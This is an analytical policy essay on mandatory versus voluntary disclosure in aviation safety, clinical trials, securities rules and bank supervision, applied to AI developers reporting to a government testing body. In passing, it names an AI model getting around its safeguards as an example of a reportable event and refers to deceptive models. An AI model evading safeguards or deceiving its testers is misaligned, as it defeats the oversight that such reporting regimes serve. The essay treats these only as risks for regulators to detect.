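According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report certain kinds of events, and the state can fine those who don't. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and an official who breaches their confidentiality commits an offense. An employer can still retrain a controller or take one off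 duty, but not as a punishment.

The law also makes it risky to stay silent. If a controller's mistake brings two planes too close together, the pilots have to report it, and the controller is protected only by reporting it too. In the terms of Kaplow and Shavell's model, detection is likely and a controller who owns up loses almost nothing.

In the first year, controllers filed 980 reports with Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, compared with 15 the year before. The figures come from *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by GAIN, an international network of airlines, unions and regulators. Most of the 980 reports concerned things like radio failures and small deviations from procedure, which controllers had hardly ever reported before. Reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so all 15 of the earlier reports were apparently of this kind. A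 like-for-like comparison therefore gives roughly a threefold increase, and the totals overstate the law's effect. A threefold increase is still large for the kind of event a controller would most want to hide.

Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference. Some of the gain may have been a recovery from the damage done in 1997. If, when the law was introduced, pilots were still filing half as many reports as in 1996, a 75 percent rise would have returned them to only 88 percent of the 1996 level.

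The increase lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen put the average at about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. The reports were also useful. Many described planes that had nearly strayed onto a runway, and analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flyers at one airport with a complicated layout. The regulator ran a campaign in the autumn of 2002. Runway incursions by private Danish aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, perhaps because people had become more alert to them, and then fell every year to 9 in 2006.

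Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the secrecy at the same time. Naviair also briefed its controllers at length, let them report electronically, set up a new investigation department and told people what their reports had led to. So nobody can say how much the duty itself contributed. But this record doesn't fit the prediction that compulsion produces minimal compliance. The one sharp fall in Danish reporting came under the voluntary system, after the regulator lost control of the information it had been given.

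Other European evidence suggests that fear of punishment is the main obstacle to reporting. Police prosecuted three Dutch air traffic controllers in 2000 over a runway incident, and FlightGlobal cites Dutch controllers' later reporting record as evidence that harsh treatment discourages people from reporting. According to another FlightGlobal article, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, blamed poor incident reporting on the lack of legal protection in most countries.

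### Regulation 376/2014

A 2003 directive required European Union members to collect reports of aviation incidents, but people still feared the consequences of reporting, and countries differed in what they counted. Since November 2015, Regulation 376/2014 has required aviation workers to report events on a common list within 72 hours. It also requires companies and authorities to run a channel for voluntary reports of anything else that seems relevant to safety.

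The regulation protects reporters under a principle the industry calls "just culture". Honest mistakes go unpunished, but the protection does not cover willful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, according to SKYbrary's *European Union Regulations*. Each country has to name a body to enforce these rules.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) counted just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, a rise of about 45 percent. The Commission's contractor projected the earlier trend forward, allowing for the growth in flights, and the actual numbers were clearly higher than the projection. Reports were also about 10 percent more complete, measured by how many of the required fields people filled in.

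The Commission was evaluating its own law, though, and a completed field in a report isn't necessarily informative. Much of the reporting was already compulsory in 2015, so the comparison shows what happened when the EU widened and standardized an existing duty and added protections. It is weaker evidence of what happens when reporting first becomes compulsory.

It also can't show whether people kept volunteering information beyond the compulsory list, which is the question that matters most for candor. Many national authorities store compulsory and voluntary reports together without labeling them, so the one large system designed to run both kinds of reporting side by side has no reliable count of the voluntary reports.

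The promised protection was also patchy. The Commission found that 11 countries had failed to name an enforcement body, and only 4 of 31 industry participants at a workshop knew whether their country had one. Reporting still rose. Perhaps people cared more about confidentiality in daily practice than about a formal body, or perhaps much of the rise came from companies passing on routine events that nobody had feared reporting.

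National authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyze them, and 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to a report after they sent it. AISI would run short of time sooner than an aviation authority, since largely the same people would read developers' reports and test the models.

### Drug trials and the one-year deadline

Drug research offers evidence about companies, which have products to protect. To win approval for a new drug, a company must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, but for a long time it could choose which to publish.

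Congress narrowed that choice in 2007. The organization behind a trial must now enter it in a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. Because the law left unclear which trials it covered, the government wrote a clarifying rule, which took effect in January 2017. The requirements still exclude the earliest drug trials and purely observational studies, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes.

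Compliance has been poor but has apparently improved:

| Source and date of the data | Results posted within a year | Results posted at all |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, September 2013 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA, 2026 | not given | 70.4% |

The first row comes from Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, and the second from DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. In its own analysis, which Clinical Leader (2026) describes, the FDA found no results for 29.6 percent of eligible studies. The rows aren't strictly comparable because, before the 2017 rule, researchers had to guess which trials the law covered and included some that it didn't. Part of the improvement may therefore come from identifying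 the covered trials more accurately. DeVito and colleagues found that the share of trials with results posted on time had stopped rising by July 2018.

The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA hadn't fined anyone for missing results in at least five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. In 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and said they often fail to disclose negative results.

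Even so, trial sponsors seem to disclose more when the law requires it than when disclosure is voluntary. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined completed trials of one group of diabetes drugs. Results had been posted for 110 of the 124 trials the law covered (89 percent) and 177 of the other 687 (26 percent). The two groups differ in other ways, and trials with industry funding posted results far more often than those without, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the law.

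DeVito and colleagues found that, compared with trials run by universities and other nonprofit sponsors, industry trials had about three times the odds of reporting on time, after adjusting for other differences. Trials run by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4 percent reported on time. Unlike most professors running a single trial, companies have staff whose job is to meet legal deadlines. The leading AI developers would presumably behave more like the companies.

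That behavior looked much like minimal compliance. Reports clustered around the deadline, more so for industry trials, and industry trials that missed it were more likely than other late trials to stay unreported. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid posting anything. An AI law could close that loophole by measuring its deadline from an event the developer can't disguise, such as a model's release.

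But minimal compliance with a well-designed form can still be useful. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research that found results on the register were often more complete than the journal articles about the same trials. For many trials, results appeared only on the register.

### Declaring the question in advance

Registration may matter more than the deadline. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the drug has about a 40 percent chance of seeming to help with at least one of them, by the usual statistical standard. Researchers who can choose their main outcome afterward can report that one, but registration prevents this by making them name their main outcome in advance.

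*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, so nearly half of them might have been reported as successes under the earlier practice.

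The result is striking, but the two groups of trials differ in date as well as registration, and Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show cause. Ordinary heart care had improved by the later period, which makes it harder for a new drug to stand out, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. The timing is also a problem, because the change came around 2000, well before the 2007 law. The study lists 18 of the 25 later trials as first funded before the register opened in 2000, so most of them probably registered partway through.

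*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) uses a better measure, comparing what companies published about their antidepressants with what they had given the FDA. Of the 37 trials of 12 older drugs that the FDA didn't consider positive, only 4 (11 percent) were published as not positive. For four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, 7 of 15 such trials (47 percent) were. The published results overstated the older drugs' benefit by 0.10 on a standard scale and the newer drugs' by 0.05.

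In the study's list of trials, eight of the 15 negative trials of newer drugs have a registry number. All eight were published in a journal, although two appeared only in a combined paper that made them look positive. Of the seven without a number, six were never published. We would expect this difference if registration makes a trial hard to leave unpublished. But five of those six tested the same drug, so one company's habits could explain most of the pattern. Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting without any new rules.

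Throughout this period the FDA had the negative results that journal readers lacked, because companies had to submit them to get approval. It also saw the plans for trials before they began, so a company couldn't pretend that a trial had never happened. In Dye's model, firms can withhold bad news because outsiders don't know whether they have looked for it, but the FDA did know. A government AI tester could similarly ask developers to file a list of the dangerous-capability tests they intend to run before they run them.

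But a drug company can't avoid these reporting duties by skipping trials, because it needs trials to sell its drugs, whereas an AI developer can choose not to run a speculative test.

### Regulation FD and the end of the private briefing

Until 2000, American companies often gave favored stock analysts private hints about coming earnings. The Securities and Exchange Commission ended this in October 2000 with Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure". Under the rule, a company that tells market professionals something important must tell the public at the same time, or promptly afterward if the disclosure was accidental. The rule doesn't require companies to say anything, and opponents predicted that they would keep quiet rather than speak publicly.

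Researchers disagree about what happened, partly because they measured different things. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003), in *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment*, found that companies issued more public forecasts and that share prices reflected upcoming earnings at least as well as before the rule. Bailey, Li, Mao and Zhong (2003), in *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information*, also found that companies disclosed more publicly, but only about the current quarter, and that analysts' forecasts differed more from one another.

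The average results hid differences between companies. Wang (2007), in *Private Earnings Guidance and Its Implications for Disclosure Regulation*, looked at companies that had probably been briefing analysts privately. About half began giving guidance publicly, and the rest stopped giving it. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira found that small companies lost analysts and had to pay more to raise money, while large ones coped. In all these studies, the rule's effects are hard to separate from those of the collapse of technology shares and a change in how exchanges quoted prices, both of which came within months of the rule.

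Regulation FD is the closest precedent for losing private conversations. It banned them, and roughly half of the companies that had relied on such conversations replaced them with nothing. A duty to report to AISI, by contrast, would still allow private conversations, unless the law also required AISI to publish what developers told it.

Credit-rating agencies allow a rough comparison because they were exempt from Regulation FD and could still receive confidential information from companies. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational Effects of Regulation FD*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to rating changes after the rule. This suggests that companies kept sharing confidential information with the agencies, which now knew things other people didn't.

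### Banks that report too much

American banks must file a suspicious-activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money. They can get into serious trouble for missing a case but risk almost nothing by reporting an innocent customer. Their filings rose from roughly 160,000 in 2000 to more than 500,000 in 2005, as enforcement toughened after the September 11 attacks.

Takáts (2011) explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* why this could leave the government knowing less. A bank knows more about its customers than investigators do, and it helps them most by picking out the few who look really suspicious. When the fine for failing to report one is very high, the bank reports doubtful cases too, so investigators can no longer tell which ones worried it, and reporting every transaction would tell them no more than reporting none.

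Suppose, for illustration, that a report costs a bank $50 and the authorities discover one in ten of the laundering cases it fails to report. If the fine is $10,000, the bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 5 percent chance of being money laundering. If the fine is $1 million, that threshold falls to 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000.

Takáts found the American record consistent with the theory, since reports multiplied without a matching rise in prosecutions, and suggested lower fines and even a small fee for each report. The record also fits other explanations. Banks may have been reporting too little before, and investigators can search a large database for people they already suspect, which makes an unremarkable report more valuable than it looks.

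A developer's lawyers could respond to a harsh AI law in the same way. They might send AISI every anomaly from every training run, with the one that frightened the engineers mixed in among the rest. This differs from the complicated reports in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment, because the developer could be protecting itself without trying to hide anything.

### Which rules went with which result

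| Result | Where it happened | Features of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| More information | Denmark after 2001; the EU after 2015; American drug trials | Defined events or results; a standard form; in aviation, protection for the reporter |
| Less information | Denmark after the 1997 release; about half of the companies that had briefed analysts privately | Private information became public, and silence remained legal |
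| More reports with less in them | American banks | A vague trigger; heavy penalties for silence; almost no cost for reporting too much |

The first and last rows both involve compulsory reporting and penalties for not reporting, so compulsion can't by itself explain why one set of reports was useful and the other wasn't. Danish aviation workers could be fined, but they didn't overwhelm the regulator with reports. In 2002 it received fewer reports than Denmark had license holders (more than 6,000). The most likely reason is that aviation workers had to report events on a list, while banks had to report suspicions, which have no natural limit.

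A list of reportable AI events, such as a model getting around its safeguards, would keep the number of reports manageable, but the oddities that testers most want to hear about are often ones nobody has thought to list. The European system requires reports of listed events and invites reports of anything else, with protection for both. This is a sensible way to preserve candor under a mandate, but nobody knows how well it works because voluntary reports aren't counted separately. An AI tester could avoid that problem by labeling each report as mandatory or voluntary from the start.

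## Bank supervision, where examination is compulsory and talks are confidential

The Danish and European aviation laws work only if somebody files a report, but American law lets bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs without waiting for one. A banker who lies to them or obstructs them can go to prison. Examiners and bankers also talk constantly and in private. If compulsion generally destroyed candor, banking is one of the places we would expect to see it.

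### What examiners see and what they keep secret

Most American banks have a full on-site examination every 12 or 18 months. Examiners read internal documents, review loans and question managers. At large banks, this work is nearly continuous. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and one of the main federal bank supervisors, assigns a dedicated team to each American banking group with assets of $100 billion or more. The team meets managers regularly and reads the bank's internal risk reports. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered banks, has long kept resident examiners at the largest ones.

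An examination ends in a rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), known as CAMELS after the six areas it covers, which include capital, management and liquidity. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and delay a merger. Examiners also issue warnings called "matters requiring attention", with a separate version for urgent problems. If the bank doesn't fix the problems, its supervisors can negotiate a private agreement with it, and after that they can issue public orders or remove managers.

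Almost everything in bank supervision short of a public order is secret. Ratings, examination reports and warnings are "confidential supervisory information", which belongs to the agency, so a bank may not publish even its own good rating. Freedom of information law exempts examination reports from disclosure. Since 2006, a bank that gives its supervisor a privileged legal memo can still withhold it from everyone else, so its lawyers have one less good reason to object to sharing it. Danish pilots had no such protection before the 2001 law.

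### Britain's duty to be open

American law punishes bankers for lying to examiners but has no equally general rule requiring them to volunteer information. Britain has such a rule. Principle 11 of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, requires a firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators and to tell the FCA anything about itself "of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". Fundamental Rule 7 of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, is nearly the same.

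Principle 11 mandates candor itself. Under an ordinary reporting law, a company lawyer who wants to keep quiet can ask whether the event is on the list. Under Principle 11, the lawyer has to ask whether the regulator would want to know, and can't defend silence by saying that no rule mentions the event. Minimal compliance is therefore much riskier, because the rule's wording already covers most of what the rule is meant to achieve.

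Regulators have enforced this duty to disclose against large firms. In 2013 the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, fined companies in the Prudential insurance group £30 million for failing to tell it early enough about a plan to buy AIA, a large Asian insurer. The regulator learned of the plan only after it leaked to the press. In 2010 it fined Goldman Sachs's London arm £17.5 million for not telling it about an American fraud investigation. The regulator accepted that Goldman hadn't set out to hide anything. People in the firm knew about the investigation, but Goldman had no reliable way of informing the staff who dealt with the regulator.

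The Goldman case seems the more instructive of the two for anyone worried about engineers and lawyers. A duty on the firm gives it a reason to make sure that what an employee notices reaches the person who phones the regulator. Without that duty, telling the regulator depends on somebody's goodwill.

Fines reflect only the breaches that were discovered, though, so they don't measure how often firms obey. The standard is also vague, and vagueness helped lead American banks to flood the authorities with suspicious-activity reports. A supervisor who deals with the same few large firms every week can at least tell them to stop sending trivia, which is harder for an agency that receives filings from thousands of banks.

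So compulsion and trust can coexist. British firms must be open with their supervisors, who rely on judgment and regular conversation to work out what firms should disclose. It is harder to tell whether bankers say more under this duty than they would without it. The best evidence on how firms respond to tougher supervision comes from the United States.

### The same bank under two examiners

The best test of the candor argument would compare how the same firm deals with a harsher body and a gentler one, and American banking comes close to providing that comparison. State-chartered banks have two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, on a schedule that doesn't depend on how the bank is doing.

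*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. Both applied identical rules, but federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades. State examiners made slightly more of the upgrades. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the typical variation in a single bank's rating over time. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

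After a federal examination, banks also reported more overdue and nonperforming loans and lower profits in their quarterly accounts. These effects were small, between 3 and 5 percent of a bank's usual variation for each extra quarter of federal oversight. Some began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. Agarwal and his coauthors call that window-dressing, but supervisors should welcome it if it means that banks report bad loans sooner because a tough examiner is coming.

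This is decent evidence that strictness doesn't make firms hide more in their compulsory accounts. It is weaker evidence about candor in conversation, which the accounts don't record. The researchers considered whether the two kinds of supervisor might work as good cop and bad cop, with bankers confiding in the gentler state examiners. They thought this unlikely, and the supervision experts they consulted knew of no extra information that banks gave up because of the arrangement.

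States with relatively lenient examiners also had more bank failures. For an individual bank, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between its federal and state ratings was associated with a 40 percent higher chance of severe distress later. If bankers were giving state examiners useful confidential information, it wasn't enough to offset the leniency.

The experts reported only impressions, and the examiners differed in more than leniency. State departments had less money and fewer skilled staff, and they were more lenient with banks when local unemployment was high. The banks on the rotation were healthy and mostly small, with average assets of no more than about $160 million at the start. Their managers may have had less to hide than a company with a frontier model, and fewer lawyers to help them hide it. Both examiners could punish the bank, so the study compares two degrees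 of compulsion and includes no voluntary arrangement like AISI's.

### Making banks correct their accounts

A supervisor can also catch what a bank has left out. Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, studied cases in which banks had to restate accounts they had already filed. They measured each state regulator's strictness by how far its ratings differed from federal ratings of the same banks, much as Agarwal and his coauthors did. According to Chicago Booth's summary, *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, in data from 2001 through 2010, banks with stricter state regulators were significantly more likely to restate their accounts and to report lower income when they did.

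The effect was strongest at banks with riskier assets, and it became clear in 2007, as the housing crisis was beginning. It faded after 2008, apparently because lenient regulators were by then examining banks more closely too. Costello and colleagues count their results as evidence against the idea that strict regulators keep quiet about a shaky bank for fear of starting a panic.

But a restatement requires both a mistake and someone to catch it, so a state with many restatements might have had banks with worse bookkeeping. Banks were also not randomly assigned to states. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) avoids much of these problems by using the dates of individual examinations. The chance that a bank would revise its past income or capital rose a little in the two months before an examination and jumped during and just after it. Among banks on the rotation, the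 jump was bigger when federal examiners were in charge.

In a quarter following an examination, a bank within a year of failing had a 30 percent chance of revising its capital downward and a 2 percent chance of revising it upward. Revisions after examinations accounted for up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years. An earlier study, *Financial statements and reality*, also found that banks with new or growing troubles often underreported them significantly, intentionally or not.

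These findings suggest that neither a reporting law nor friendly relations would be enough to bring out the worst news. The banks had a legal duty to file accurate accounts, but many of those in trouble filed flattering ones until an examiner arrived. Examiners found much of the worst news through their own inspections, which is consistent with the re-measured chimneys in Gujarat.

Examiners often change a bank's judgments. Gopalan, Imdieke and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on External Assurance in Bank Monitoring*, studied banks that had lost an outside check on their internal controls. During examinations, these banks reported more loans as "non-accrual", meaning roughly that they no longer expected to collect in full. They didn't report more loans as past due, which is mainly a matter of counting days. Apparently, the borrowers were no worse than before, but the examiners had made the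 banks less optimistic about them.

An AI developer makes similar judgments when it decides whether an odd test result is a warning sign. A tester who can see the raw results can dispute the developer's interpretation, as an examiner can dispute the value of a loan. AISI usually sees the model and whatever results the developer chooses to share. A right to inspect internal test records would bring it closer to a bank examiner's position, though examiners have generations of experience recognizing bad loans and nobody has that kind of experience with deceptive models.

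Some evidence points the other way. Large American banks became less likely to issue earnings forecasts containing bad news after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened their rules, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Banking Regulation on Voluntary Disclosures*. This looks like the crowding out that opponents of an AI mandate predict. However, the forecasts went to investors, and the banks also gave investors more forecasts of other kinds, such as dividend forecasts. Banks might well tell the public less as they have to tell their supervisors more in confidence.

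Strict supervision also had drawbacks. Correia and his coauthors found that during the 2008 financial crisis, banks that happened to be assigned stricter examiners early on were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4 percent, and lent less while they stayed open. Closing bad banks sooner saved the deposit insurance fund money. But a banker who knows these odds has reason to be guarded with a strict examiner, so it matters that examiners can see the books whatever the banker tells them.

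### Silicon Valley Bank

On March 9, 2023, depositors pulled more than $40 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mainly served technology companies and their investors. Managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10. Within weeks, the Federal Reserve, which had been SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own performance. The review included supervisory material that the Federal Reserve would normally have kept confidential, according to its *Preface* (2023).

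According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, SVB had invested heavily in securities that would lose value if interest rates rose. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed that risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they had finished.

Much the same happened with the bank's management. In late 2021 a new team of examiners considered rating SVB's governance deficient. They and their superiors decided they couldn't yet support a downgrade, because another team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months before. The downgrade came in August 2022. Such a downgrade would normally lead to a private agreement requiring the bank to fix its problems, but the agreement was still a draft when the bank collapsed.

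On December 1, 2022, the examiners sent senior officials a memo about how SVB would cope with a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the examiners warned in the memo that the bank would take serious losses if it had to sell securities to pay them. Three months later the bank sold securities at a loss, and the run began the day after it announced the sale.

If an SVB manager had told the Fed in 2021 that the bank was handling its risks badly, it would have made little difference, because the examiners had already documented most of this. The review says they failed to appreciate how serious the weaknesses were, and SVB had changed the assumptions in its own models in ways that made its risks look smaller. A developer that picks the thresholds for its own danger tests could also make its risks look smaller, and do so openly. But the bigger failure came after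 the examiners had the information.

Staff told the reviewers they had hesitated because, from about 2018, they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing one. No written policy required this, but they responded by waiting for further examinations. Such a system makes poor use of candor, because the most useful thing an insider can offer early on is often a suspicion that neither side can prove. An AI tester that had to justify each warning to a legal standard could be unable to act on developers' doubts, even if they shared many of them honestly.

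SVB was not unusual in this respect. According to the Federal Reserve's SVB review, the Fed's inspector general had reviewed 35 bank failures from 2009 to 2011 and noted that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time to make the bank's directors deal with them. Most failing banks don't surprise supervisors. Correia and his coauthors found that 70 percent of ratings in the last year before failure were a 5, the worst possible, and only 7 percent were a 1 or 2.

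Secrecy may have made the delay easier. When SVB failed, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and its depositors couldn't know about them. Publicity would have created pressure to act, though it might also have started the run. Research by Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy, described by Chicago Booth, found that once American regulators had to publish their enforcement orders, banks under an order failed nearly nine months sooner than banks under secret orders had, even though they improved their capital. Some of those banks probably needed closing. Still, a manager who expects publication has much more to lose by speaking frankly to an examiner, which is the usual argument for keeping examinations secret.

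The SVB case shows that neither testing nor candor is worth much if nobody acts on what it reveals. AISI has even fewer ways to act than the Fed's examiners did. Giving it similar powers wouldn't guarantee action, since the Fed's powers didn't.

### Box-ticking and the Fed's new rules

Many bankers instead conclude from SVB that examiners were focusing on the wrong things. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) criticized supervision for becoming like management consulting. It said that examiners already had considerable powers but needed to direct them at the core risks that sank SVB.

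Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, has rebuilt supervision around this idea. In November 2025 the Fed published principles telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. Jones Day's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach to Supervision* (2025) told clients to expect fewer "check-the-box" requirements. Sweet (2025) reported for the Associated Press that trade groups praised the principles and that Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, criticized them. Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles as Fed Governor Barr cautions against narrowing* (2025) reports that Barr, who had commissioned the SVB review and was still a Fed governor, warned against narrowing oversight. Bowman said in the Federal Reserve's (2025) announcement that the Fed was "sharpening" its focus, not narrowing it.

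SVB's 31 open warnings partly support both of them. Only one was about interest-rate risk and six were about liquidity, while more than a dozen concerned computer systems and data. That fits Bowman's complaint. But in three of the most urgent warnings, from May 2022, examiners said that the board, the internal auditors and the risk-management program were ineffective. These criticisms of process were right. Examiners can often see a weak process before it leads to a loss, so if they have to wait for the loss, they will act too late.

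The Fed went further in April 2026. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) lets staff issue a warning about a bank's soundness only if a problem has done significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm". This raises the burden of proof that SVB's examiners had found inhibiting. The memo says that a loss big enough to leave a bank short of capital at market prices would clearly qualify, so SVB's losses on its securities in 2022 might well have justified a warning, though its bad governance in 2021 probably wouldn't have.

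Examiners must also generally accept confirmation from a bank's internal auditors that it has fixed a problem, unless they have found those auditors ineffective. Examiners did not find SVB's internal auditors ineffective until 2022.

Under one of the new rules, if a bank finds a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts to fix it in a reasonable way, examiners should normally record a nonbinding observation instead of a formal warning. The FAA offers airlines a similar deal, though bank examiners can still look through the files. The rule rewards banks for looking for problems, which partly addresses the worry that a duty to disclose discourages firms from doing so. But it doesn't say how early a bank must disclose a deficiency, so a bank could avoid a warning by disclosing one just before examiners find it.

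The overhaul has continued. In September 2026, Bowman said early results from a new review of the SVB failure supported changing how Fed supervisors report (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). In October she announced a reorganization into five regions and plans to raise the size at which banks face the tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). SVB had grown from $71 billion to $211 billion in two years under the lighter standards for smaller banks, and the first Fed review attributed part of the delay to the bank's late and abrupt move to the stricter ones.

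If lighter supervision makes firms more candid, we should now see American banks bringing more of their problems to examiners unprompted. The Fed could test this by recording who spotted each problem first and how long the bank had known about it.

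## Audits and investigations of drug makers and Boeing

Bank examiners can check a bank's accounts against its loan files. Drug and aircraft regulators depend much more on what companies send them, and it usually takes an audit, a lawsuit or a congressional inquiry to discover what a company left out.

### Late reports of harm

A drug company that hears of a serious and unexpected reaction in a patient has 15 days to tell the FDA. It only has to pass on what the doctor or patient reported, and doesn't have to judge whether its drug was to blame.

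Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined more than 1.6 million of these reports from 2004 to 2014. According to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews 2015), about 90 percent arrived on time. But about 12 percent of the reports involving a death were late, compared with about 9 percent of the others. The longer a report was overdue, the more likely it was to involve a death.

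Karaca-Mandic said that investigating an event can take longer than 15 days, according to Minnesota Daily's *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*. Deaths may well take the longest to investigate. That could innocently explain a delay of a few weeks, but the researchers saw no practical reason for delays of several months. Marinovic thought the study probably understated the problem, because a company can also avoid the deadline by classifying a reaction as not serious or by misstating when it learned of the reaction. The FDA has sent companies warnings about both practices.

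A company can also avoid having much to report. Bayer didn't process all the reports it had received suggesting that its cholesterol drug cerivastatin carried ten times the usual risk of a dangerous form of muscle damage. In a memo that emerged in litigation, an official wrote that Bayer had to give the FDA bad news if asked, but couldn't give what it didn't have. Lawyers for patients presented the memo as evidence of concealment. The memo's reasoning is also close to what Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts for a firm that has to disclose whatever it learns.

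Medical device makers have 30 days to report a death, injury or malfunction. Researchers studied 4.4 million of their reports from September 2019 through 2022 and found that 71 percent were on time and about 14 percent late, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. The rest had missing or invalid dates. About 7 percent of death reports were late, compared with 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the lateness may reflect a few companies more than how firms generally behave under a mandate.

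Both studies could count only the reports that companies sent, so "90 percent on time" doesn't mean that the FDA received 90 percent of what drug companies knew.

Voluntary reporting of drug reactions seems to miss far more. Doctors and patients in the United States don't have to report reactions. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which a median of 94 percent of adverse reactions went unreported. The comparison is loose, because a doctor may not realize that a drug caused the problem, whereas a company is only passing on reports it has already received.

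Under an AI law with a short deadline, developers would probably file most reports on time too. They would still decide which incidents were serious enough to report, and a six-month delay would matter more than it does with drugs, because the developer might have replaced the model by then.

### Rejection letters and press releases

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing what is wrong. These letters were long confidential, so investors and patients usually learned only what the company chose to say about them. Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, gives the results:

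| What the FDA's letters said | Number in the letters | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| Any criticism | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Criticism of the drug's safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| The company must run a new clinical trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| More patients died on the drug | 7 | 1 |

Many of the 687 criticisms were probably too technical for a press release, but leaving out the deaths is harder to excuse. Companies were much more likely to mention the demand for a new trial, which investors would have found out about anyway.

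In another FDA study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) looked at applications so incomplete that the agency refused to review them. They found that companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals, although they announce about 88 percent of the new-drug applications they submit. Companies listed on American stock markets disclosed 14 of their 42 refusals. Privately held companies disclosed one of 35, and that company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Listed companies have a legal duty to tell investors important news, which may explain much of the gap, though they also have more people asking them questions.

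These studies measure how candid drug companies were with the public, not with the FDA, which wrote the letters. They are relevant to AI because the public often learns of AISI's findings from developers' safety documents. If developers summarize AISI's criticisms the way drug companies summarized the FDA's, readers won't see most of them.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old letters about drugs it had since approved, and said that companies often misrepresented its reasons for rejecting a drug. That September it released 89 more, including letters about drugs still awaiting a decision, and promised to publish new ones promptly. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, note that the agency left most clinical criticism readable but blacked out much of the manufacturing detail.

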